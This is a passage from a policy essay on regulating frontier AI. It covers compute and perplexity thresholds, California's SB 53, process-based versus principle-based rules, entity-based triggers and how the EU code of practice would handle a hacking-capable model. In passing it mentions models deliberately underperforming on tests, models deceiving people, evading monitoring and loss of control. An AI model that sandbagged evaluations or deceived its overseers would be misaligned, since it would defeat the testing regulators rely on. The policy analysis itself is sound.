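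Some duties, however, apply to individual models. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but a covered company doesn't have to publish one for a model below the compute threshold. Successive upgrades can push a model over the threshold, because SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a first version and 1.5 × 10^25 on each of two upgrades, the first upgrade stays under the threshold at 9.5 × 10^25 and the second crosses it at 1.1 × 10^26, even though the second might be no more dangerous than the first.

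The disclosure matters less in the EU, where a model trained with a fifth of 10^26 operations is still at twice the threshold. But it weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds everywhere, that compute is easy to verify. According to Kaplan, public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so evidently only the developer can count the operations precisely. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months before Anthropic volunteered the information.

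### Lowering the line, or adding another test

The simplest fix is to keep updating the compute threshold. The European Commission already has the power to do this, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Changing the threshold there requires a new statute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027.

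A regulator that can change the threshold still has to decide which models it should cover. If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. At the sixfold rate, the EU threshold would need to drop from 10^25 to 10^23 in about two years and seven months. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes roughly that much compute, so the law would reach many of the small firms it was meant to spare. If the aim is to cover only the leading developers, the threshold should follow the amount of compute they use. California chose the second aim. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* instructs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A model could then fall outside the law because others had overtaken it, even if it remained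 as useful to a criminal as when it was released.

The EU's second repair is to let the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission weighs seven criteria, including the number of users, the quality of the training data and benchmark results. Designation is the best answer to efficient or distilled models because it doesn't depend on how they became capable. But the Commission must first notice the model, which will often happen after release. Caputo doubts that the AI Office has the staff to look far beyond a few well-known companies, and expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies.

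Lawmakers can also write a capability test into the law. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The test would have adjusted automatically as training became more efficient. After companies complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the test and added a condition that training must also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this reversed the effect. The benchmark test had brought in cheap models if they were capable enough, while the cost condition excluded them even if they crossed the compute threshold. But the benchmark test would have required developers to guess a model's score before training, and benchmarks also go out of date. A firmer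 test could only use the finished model, so the regulator would lose the early notice that made compute attractive.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure that developers can track during training. He suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that they compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the loss that scaling laws forecast. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. On 30 November Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, called more broadly for limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

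Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This would be an industry standard, but a legislature could use the same measurements in law. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects efficiency gains in pretraining. If a company halves the computation it needs to reach a given perplexity, its model counts for less against a compute threshold but the same against a perplexity limit.

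Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection is the strongest, because both companies' figures support it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) interprets OpenAI's published graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including o3.

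Pretraining has improved quickly again since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores have not accelerated to match, and researchers disagree about why. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be.

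Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to it. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike the proposal. The comparison problem looks fixable, though. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set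 of texts for testing every company.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the company's training code and data. A limit could also leave companies with a stock of unused improvements. They could apply these all at once if the limit were lifted, or thieves could steal them before then.

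As an alternative, Kaplan proposes combining tests of the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring with measures of the share of model development that AI does. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. This approach covers far more of what regulators care about, but it has no single numerical trigger, and outsiders would have to judge evidence that only the company can supply. Larsen and colleagues would still accept the perplexity limit as a start if a reasonable third party decided when a company had reached it. Pachocki did not say who that third party should be.

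## The proposal to regulate developers' processes instead of model capabilities

Regulators can use compute and perplexity to decide which developers to watch, but not to determine what a developer should do with a model that can break into banks' computer systems. A legislature could require specific measures, such as a particular test or filter, or it could set a goal and let the developer decide how to reach it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that governments should start mostly with goals, watch closely how developers pursue them, and add detailed instructions later, once people know which ones work.

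### Rules and principles

They use driving as an example. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Drivers know exactly what the rule allows, and the police can enforce it with a camera. But the rule's writer has to choose the right number in advance, and 70 is too fast on ice. The principle still works on ice, but drivers and police may disagree about what is reasonable, so someone has to settle each case separately.

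An equivalent rule for frontier AI might fix how long testers let a model run when they check its hacking skills. If a government had set the limit at 10 million tokens, a developer could have followed the rule and still missed the abilities that appeared in AISI's tests only at 50 million. A principle such as "test your model adequately" would not go out of date in this way. But a developer would not know in advance whether 10 million tokens was enough, and a regulator who thought it wasn't would have to justify that judgment.

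Rules can also encourage companies to follow the wording and ignore the purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The example is odd because this was fraud, and a company willing to commit it would hardly have respected a vaguer duty to build clean cars. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road, so the scandal is better evidence for independent testing than for principles.

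Process rules fall somewhere between the two. Schuett and colleagues list "management-based regulation", the scholarly name for process rules, among several labels for the principle-based approach, but note that some scholars think the labels differ in substance. The difference matters for AI because a developer with a dangerous model can fully comply with a duty to carry out and document a risk assessment while breaching a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. Most serious proposals therefore combine a principle that sets the goal with a process that makes the company show how it tried to meet it.

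A law can also make each requirement as specific as current knowledge allows, then make it more or less specific later. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants. The rules did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and were widely thought too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulation move the other way, from principles towards detailed rules. They reason that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the American military had developed the technology, while AI regulators know less than the AI industry.

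### Who should fill in the detail

Even under a principle, somebody still has to decide details like how many tokens to use. That could be the legislature, a regulator, a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization, or the developer.

Schuett and colleagues first ask what level of detail a requirement should not exceed. The answer depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour reduces it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They then ask who should write the detail. That depends on which body has the expertise, how often the text will need to change, whose interests the body serves, and whether anyone can overrule it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government published before its 2023 AI summit, and reach very different answers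 for two of them.

Developers can try to prevent misuse in many ways, such as restricting who uses a model, training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, reviewing usage logs, and preparing to withdraw it quickly. Schuett and colleagues would keep the requirement to prevent misuse quite abstract, because the best techniques keep changing. For several years, developers taught models to refuse mainly by rewarding answers that human reviewers preferred. By 2024, researchers had evidence that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required the older method could have held back the newer one. In their view, even standards bodies should set objectives, such as how well safeguards must resist users' attempts to get around them, and let developers choose how to meet them.

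Mythos fits this analysis because Anthropic's main safeguard in April 2026 was to give the model only to selected partners, a measure that a law listing approved filters might not have covered. But an abstract duty to "take adequate measures against misuse" leaves the hardest judgement to the developer. Anthropic would still have had to decide whether roughly fifty organisations was too many.

Rules on reporting information to the government can be much more specific. Regulators already know roughly what they need, many developers already publish summaries of their models, and governments routinely collect information from companies. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, so the rules should spell out what they must disclose. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can write these requirements themselves instead of delegating them to standards bodies that industry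 may influence. Training compute is an obvious candidate, since a one-line reporting rule would have given regulators exact figures for Claude long before Anthropic's partial disclosure in December 2026.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". A developer could comply by adopting a good safety framework that specifies which abilities would require stronger safeguards and commits the company to pause if it cannot provide them. Regulators and independent experts should closely monitor how developers apply these principles. The paper suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Some regulators might also work permanently in developers' offices. Finally,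 the paper recommends that governments urgently hire people who can assess safety cases.

Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind this advice:

- A: People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- B: Many safety practices are still new, so it is often unclear what a developer should do.
- C: Developers are best placed to invent better practices, because they have the researchers, the money and full access to the models.
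- D: Developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and competition pushes them to spend too little on safety.
- E: Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- F: Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- G: Frontier developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires, because they are few and rich.

Assumptions A and B still look right after Mythos. Schuett and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether assumption D favors principles or rules. Companies that would rather spend less on safety may interpret a principle in their own favor or game a rule. Somebody has to watch them in either case, so the argument depends heavily on assumption F.

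Regulators can plausibly judge a developer's safety case without knowing how to build the model, because checking is usually easier than inventing. But an examiner who cannot see the evidence or doesn't know what a good test looks like will approve a bad safety case. Britain's AISI shows that a government can build this expertise, though most governments may not have done so. Caputo's doubts about the size of the EU's AI Office suggest that even a large regulator may struggle.

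Schuett and colleagues say a more detailed rulebook may be preferable if people reject some of these assumptions. It would make more sense if adequate safety measures already existed, if academics or other outsiders could improve them as well as developers can, and if legal certainty mattered a great deal. They thought none of these conditions held for AI in 2024.

### Evidence from factories and banks

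Governments used process rules long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) is the classic explanation of when such rules make sense. A government can tell a company which technology to use, limit the harm it may cause, or require it to plan how it will prevent harm. Prescribing a technology works if companies are similar, and limiting harm works if inspectors can measure it. When companies differ and harm is hard to measure, requiring them to plan may be the best option.

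Food safety is one of the proposal's main examples. An inspector cannot test every chicken for salmonella, and a method that suits a slaughterhouse may not suit a cannery. Regulators therefore require many food companies to identify the steps at which contamination could occur, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they stay within it. If the oven runs too cold, the company has to follow its plan for fixing the problem. Frontier AI presents the same two difficulties, because nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented, and developers build different models with different safeguards.

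The best-known statistical test, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007), used data on toxic chemicals from just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants. During the 1990s, 14 states had laws requiring plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. Bennear compared changes at these plants with changes at plants in other states. The planning laws were associated with a drop of roughly 30% in reported toxic releases, though the effect faded after about six years.

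That is a large effect for a law that mainly made companies think about how they operated. Plants probably found savings they had overlooked, such as switching to a cheaper solvent or fixing a leaking valve, and then ran out of easy ones. It is less clear that AI developers would find such savings, because using less solvent cuts a factory's costs, while delaying a model for another month of testing costs a developer money. Plants also had to report their chemical releases every year, so Bennear could measure the result, though only from self-reported figures. A government that required AI risk assessments would have no comparable number to check after six years.

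British banking is the standard warning about regulating through broad principles. Before the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks partly through eleven such principles, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly and another to have adequate risk management. In 2007 it was promoting a move towards more principles and fewer rules. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze, it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency money, and in September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings.

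The FSA's principles already required Northern Rock to manage its risks, but the FSA failed to supervise the bank properly. In its own 2008 review, the FSA found that its supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model, and that too few people were supervising the bank. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, put some of the blame on bankers in a 2009 speech: "A principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". But banks elsewhere failed under much more detailed rules, so the crisis doesn't show that such rules would have saved Northern Rock.

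In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a legal scholar who studied the British system, had explained why it was fragile. Principles give firms freedom, but a nervous firm may copy what other firms do. Principles need enforcement to be credible, but if the regulator harshly punishes honest misreadings, firms will demand detailed rules. Principles can also build trust between a regulator and a company, but they work well only where some trust already exists. All three problems could appear in AI regulation. The last is the most worrying, because a regulator that depends on developers for information has to trust them before it has much reason to.

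### Regulating the company

Principles and process rules still need a test for which developers they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this test should be based on the company itself. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It defines that research as work on models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A legislature could choose a different figure or count only spending on computing.

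Ball and Ramakrishnan do not fully agree on what a covered company should have to do, so they set out a range of options. The lightest would require developers to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they find. A stricter law could make them write risk management plans, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in outside auditors for important decisions. The strictest option would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse some form of meaningful transparency requirements and leave the rest open.

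Proponents of a company-based trigger expect it to last longer because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was still considering California's SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the bill's compute threshold. A trigger based on a company's AI spending would have covered both models without amendment, because OpenAI was still spending heavily on AI.

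A law that regulates companies also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly. Requiring a full safety report for every update would create an absurd amount of work, but if the law covered only major releases, companies and regulators would argue about which releases were major. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report on all their models at regular intervals, and also whenever they make a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. Someone would still have to judge what counts as "a lot", but they would judge the effects of the change and wouldn't have to decide whether it created a different model.

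Some dangers have little to do with the features of any one model. A spy could steal a training method, or a disgruntled employee could sabotage a company's security. A developer could run a hundred small models together, each below a compute threshold, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Company-wide duties can cover these dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. They contrast them with drug makers, whose pills do not usually change after they leave the factory.

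The proposal's most interesting argument is that if a law applied only to models with a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid the law by not testing for that ability. This would be especially harmful now, when the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about new models. A spending trigger gives developers no reason to avoid testing, because it covers them whatever their tests find.

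Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a developer might split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating companies under common control as one. They add that such a reorganisation would be hard to hide because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

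The other objection is that the law would miss dangerous models built by smaller companies. The proposal's advocates say they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier, but they argue that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. That is true, yet the gap in the law's coverage could open quickly. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that cost $500 million in computing would cost about $14 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A company could then reproduce a frontier model's abilities while spending far less than the amount that triggers the law. An entity-based law can give a government an early view of those abilities, but it will not control them for long.

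How early regulators learn about new models also depends on what companies have to tell them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of frontier models, an idea she first published with two colleagues in 2023. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, test results, and known abilities and risks, but the model would not have to pass any test. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work, and the government could stop a model's deployment by suspending its registration. The scheme is modest, but it would have helped the many officials who spent April 2026 trying to find out what Mythos could do. However, Hadfield's registration process starts when a developer wants to deploy a model, so a company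 that used one only internally might not have to register it. She does not settle how far the checks should cover internal use.

### Objections to process rules

Vague duties are hard to enforce. If the law requires risk to be acceptable, a regulator who wants to fine a company has to prove that its judgement was bad, and the company will produce experts to defend it. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles usually cost more to enforce. They propose requiring evidence from the developer before deployment, so that a regulator can reject a weak safety case without proving that the model is dangerous. Requiring documented steps also helps, because an inspector can easily see when a required assessment is missing. This approach works well against a company that did nothing, but less well against one that did mediocre work and documented it well.

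The most serious objection to process rules that merely require companies to have a plan and follow it is that a company can write itself an easy plan. It might promise to act only when a model reaches a level of danger that its tests are unlikely to detect, and then keep that promise perfectly. Somebody outside the company must therefore judge whether the plan is good enough, which is why Schuett and colleagues emphasize oversight. Several laws and proposals now give part of this job to independent auditors, but the objection still holds if the regulator has no power to reject a bad plan.

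Another risk is that companies hire people to produce documents while engineers carry on as before. Schuett and colleagues associate box-ticking mainly with detailed rules, but a duty to "assess and document" is also easy to turn into a template. Bennear's results are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that planning changed what happened inside factories for several years, but they also suggest that the benefit fades. The obvious protection is testing the model as well as reading the company's documents. If a company reports that its model is bad at hacking and outside testers get the model to complete a 32-step attack, the regulator knows that the company's process failed, even if its records are in order.

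Large companies may gain from uncertainty about what the rules require. A firm with a hundred lawyers can work out what "acceptable" probably means and help persuade the regulator to agree, while a start-up has to guess. Schuett and colleagues reply with assumption G, that only a handful of rich companies would face these duties. A trigger of $1 billion in research spending would spare most start-ups, but large companies could still influence the rules. If regulators learn what good practice is from the leading developers, what those developers already do will tend to become the legal standard. A challenger that grows past the trigger would then have to follow rules that its competitors helped shape.

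Finally, courts may decide too late. A developer and a regulator could argue for three years about the meaning of "adequate". By then, the model would be obsolete and much stronger ones would be in use. Detailed rules would reduce this delay, but only for dangers their drafters had foreseen. It would be better to let regulators order changes while the case continues, with quick review by a judge. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to be able to correct bad practices directly. But with that power, an official could halt a useful model for a bad or political reason, and the principle's vagueness would make the decision harder to challenge.

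### Rival answers

One alternative is to regulate what people do with AI. This is a good approach for a system with a narrow job, like scoring loan applications. Bank supervisors and medical regulators already understand their own fields far better than a new AI agency would. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes, and it seems sensible to punish the person who commits fraud with a model rather than restrict the model. Developers could then experiment freely.

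Regulating how AI is used works less well for frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some dangers, such as a model's tendency to deceive people, arise during training, and a customer has little chance of detecting them. Legislators would also have to predict the important uses, as the EU tried to do in 2021. Hadfield adds that governments regulate electricity directly as well as the appliances that run on it.

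Rules on how AI is used can also become surprisingly burdensome. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans or other important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer could have needed these documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A narrower bill could avoid that result, but regulating uses will always involve far more companies than regulating developers.

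Another alternative is liability for failing to take reasonable care. One advantage over regulation is that officials don't have to predict anything. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion loss by one percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected damage, so a developer that skips it has probably been careless, whatever the danger. The standard of "reasonable care" also becomes stricter automatically as better safeguards appear. SB 1047 would have written a duty to take reasonable care into California law for the most severe harms and let the state's attorney general sue for damages.

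Supporters of liability can fairly answer the complaint that courts act too late by pointing out that companies change their behaviour because they expect to be sued. Evidence that developers fear lawsuits would strengthen that answer, and Ball at least thinks they do. Under his proposal, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, which is valuable only if those claims are a real threat.

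Liability is still a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability for a $500 billion disaster deters it no more than liability for one just large enough to bankrupt it. Victims also struggle to prove carelessness, though process rules would help by creating records of what the company tested and knew. Liability and process rules complement each other better than their supporters sometimes suggest, unless completing the process also protects the company from being sued.

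A third group would put much more effort into making society harder to damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation based on this outlook. They consider AI transformative, but expect the pace at which it transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They want many defences against AI's risks and call resilience the most neglected. Their outlook builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two of them that counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". Hadfield explicitly disagrees, and expects AI to disrupt the methods of regulation themselves.

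The case for resilience holds whichever side of that argument is right. A hospital that has patched its software and can restore its records from backups is safer against every hacking model, including one that a criminal has stolen or downloaded from abroad. This protection doesn't require developers to cooperate or regulators to foresee the model. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous abilities spread widely. Of all the alternatives, resilience deals best with the small companies and open models that an entity-based law misses.

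Resilience takes time to build. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software maintainers had fixed very few of the flaws the model had found, and many hospitals and water companies take far longer to update their systems. Defenders need to know what is coming, and process rules can require developers to share what they know. Resilience also helps less against fast, irreversible harms, such as the release of a dangerous virus. It makes more sense as a way to use the early notice that regulation can provide than as a replacement for regulation.

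The last alternative accepts process rules but would not let companies decide what counts as safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a plan for a federal law in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that letting each company define safety is the same as having no standards. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk, including hacking, weapons and loss of control over AI.

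So far this resembles what Schuett and colleagues suggest, but a federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for every framework. Government examiners would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is demanding enough. The regulator would update the standards periodically and could change technical requirements as the science improved, but it could not reduce the margin of safety. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

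ARI's proposal also includes safeguards in case it is mistaken. The entire law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the regulator would review the compute threshold regularly. Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research was done by AI, because faster research could make the standards outdated. Unlike Ball's proposal, ARI's would not protect companies from lawsuits if they followed the federal standards.

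ARI agrees with Schuett and colleagues that developers should contribute their expertise and the government should judge the result, and both expect standards to become more demanding or detailed over time. They differ mainly on whether officials already know enough to write binding minimums. Officials probably know enough to write some for hacking, because AISI has repeatable tests and a regulator could require developers to run comparable ones with a generous token budget. Researchers still disagree about what to measure for loss of control, so a binding minimum there could easily lock in the wrong test. The sensible version of ARI's plan would therefore set specific standards in some areas and keep others close to general principles, provided that the regulator could reject a bad framework in the meantime.

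## The EU code of practice and Claude Mythos

The EU's rules for the most capable models come close to the mix that Schuett and colleagues recommend. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out a few broad duties. A code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, turns those duties into steps that companies can follow and officials can check. Nine months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The code already covered the model's main danger, but it still took EU officials five months to get a version they could test.

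### Broad duties and a voluntary code

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, placing on the market or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and it must protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers. The article doesn't specify which hacking tests to run, how much risk is too much, or how many days make a delay undue.

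Until European standards bodies publish a formal standard, a company can rely on a code of practice to show that it meets these duties. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose home governments had opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

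The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. That certainty is limited, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory mainly gains a detailed text to prepare for, so it doesn't have to guess how officials will interpret Article 55.

### A hacking model goes through the code

Suppose a signatory starts a 104-day training run that will exceed the EU's compute threshold. It then spends four weeks testing the model and four more preparing a European launch. The company doesn't yet know that the model will be very good at hacking. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for what it has to send. If the company uses all the time it has, the AI Office learns about the model on this schedule:

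| Day | What the company does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Notifies the Commission of the training run | Notice that a large model is coming |
| 42 | Approves its safety framework | – |
| 49 | Sends the framework | The full plan, without redactions |
| 104 | Finishes training | – |
| 132 | Finishes testing | – |
| 160 | Launches the model in the EU | A model report, or an interim version |
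| 181 | Completes a delayed report | The full test results |

The safety framework describes how the company will decide whether a model is too dangerous. It defines levels of danger, called risk tiers, and the safeguards that each tier requires. It also estimates when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A government might learn from this forecast, months ahead, that a developer expects a breakthrough in hacking. But the company writes the forecast itself and can give a wide range of dates. The AI Office can object that the framework falls short of the state of the art that the code requires, but the company doesn't need the office's approval to continue training.

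The company then identifies the model's risks. It cannot leave out hacking, because the code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; "cyber offence"; and harmful manipulation. The entry on cyber offence mentions automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, the two skills that made Mythos alarming. The company must also look for risks outside the list, where it has more discretion. An official who thinks it missed one would have to argue that the risk was serious enough to include.

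For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One might involve a criminal gang that uses the model to break into hospitals and demand a ransom, and another a teenager who cannot code. The company's choice of scenarios affects its tests, because testers have to get at least as much out of the model as the imagined attacker could. A company that considered only the teenager could meet this requirement with simple prompts, but the AI Office could reasonably object that it had ignored more capable attackers, such as gangs.

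The code is most specific about testing. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, for example by letting it run longer, giving it tools or fine-tuning it, and must check whether it is deliberately underperforming. They need enough computing power for long runs, and the code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most risks. Some tests must be open-ended so that testers can discover unexpected skills. The code sets no token limit, so it didn't need amending when AISI showed that longer runs reveal more hacking ability. However, a developer that still stopped its tests early would now struggle to defend them.

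Independent evaluators must also test the model, but the company chooses them. The company can skip this step if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may rely partly on quick benchmarks to show that the model is as safe, which is a weak point because they could miss a hacking skill that appears only in long runs.

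The company also sets its own acceptance criteria, which determine how much risk it may take. Suppose its top hacking tier covers models that complete a simulated attack on a corporate network at least half the time, and the new model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The company could put the model in a lower tier and call the risk acceptable. But with so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model may well belong in the top tier. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be about 21% to 40%, and the company would have a much better case for the lower tier.

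The code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty but doesn't specify its size. An official could insist on more attempts, but would find it harder to argue that the tier should start at one success in ten instead of one in two. The company has to justify where it draws the line, but the code contains no figure that would prove it wrong. This is the objection to letting companies write their own plans, and the code only partly addresses it.

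If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going further. The code's examples include filtering harmful requests, training the model to refuse them, and limiting access to vetted users at first. The company must also protect the model's weights against, at a minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That standard looks low when models are good at hacking, because a smaller group using one might do the work of ten people. The company is supposed to consider the model's abilities when it sets its security goal, so the AI Office could ask for stronger protection.

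The model report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. This gives officials a lot to question, but the code does not require them to approve the report before launch. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can launch with an interim report that gives its reasons and send the results up to 15 business days later. Officials could therefore first read about the hacking tests three weeks after European customers began using the model.

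If a customer then uses the model to commit a serious cybersecurity breach, such as breaking into a bank, the company has five days to report it, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health or property. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors downstream misuse badly may report late without missing a deadline. To prevent this, the code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in police and media reports.

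The Act gives the AI Office the power to act on its objections. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require safeguards and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

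### How the EU got access to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the AI Office was already talking with the company about the code. Commission spokespeople would not say whether those talks had covered Mythos, according to a POLITICO report that O Voo do Corvo (2026) reposted. POLITICO also spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, The Decoder reported, and the German agency had not been able to test it.

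Pressure grew in May. Members of the European Parliament held a hearing on the 6th, which Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told them that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Within days, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new cybersecurity model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They wanted Anthropic to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access.

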